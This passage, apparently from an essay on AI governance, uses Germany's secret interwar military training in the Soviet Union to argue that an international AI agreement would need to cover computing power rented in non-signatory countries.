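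Outside states can also help members cheat. Germany trained pilots and tank commanders in the Soviet Union, where Allied inspectors could not go. Renting computing power abroad is far easier than moving a flying school there. The American restrictions of 16 November already cover overseas data centres that rent to Chinese customers, and an AI agreement would have to apply the same rule to American companies that rent chips in countries that have not signed.
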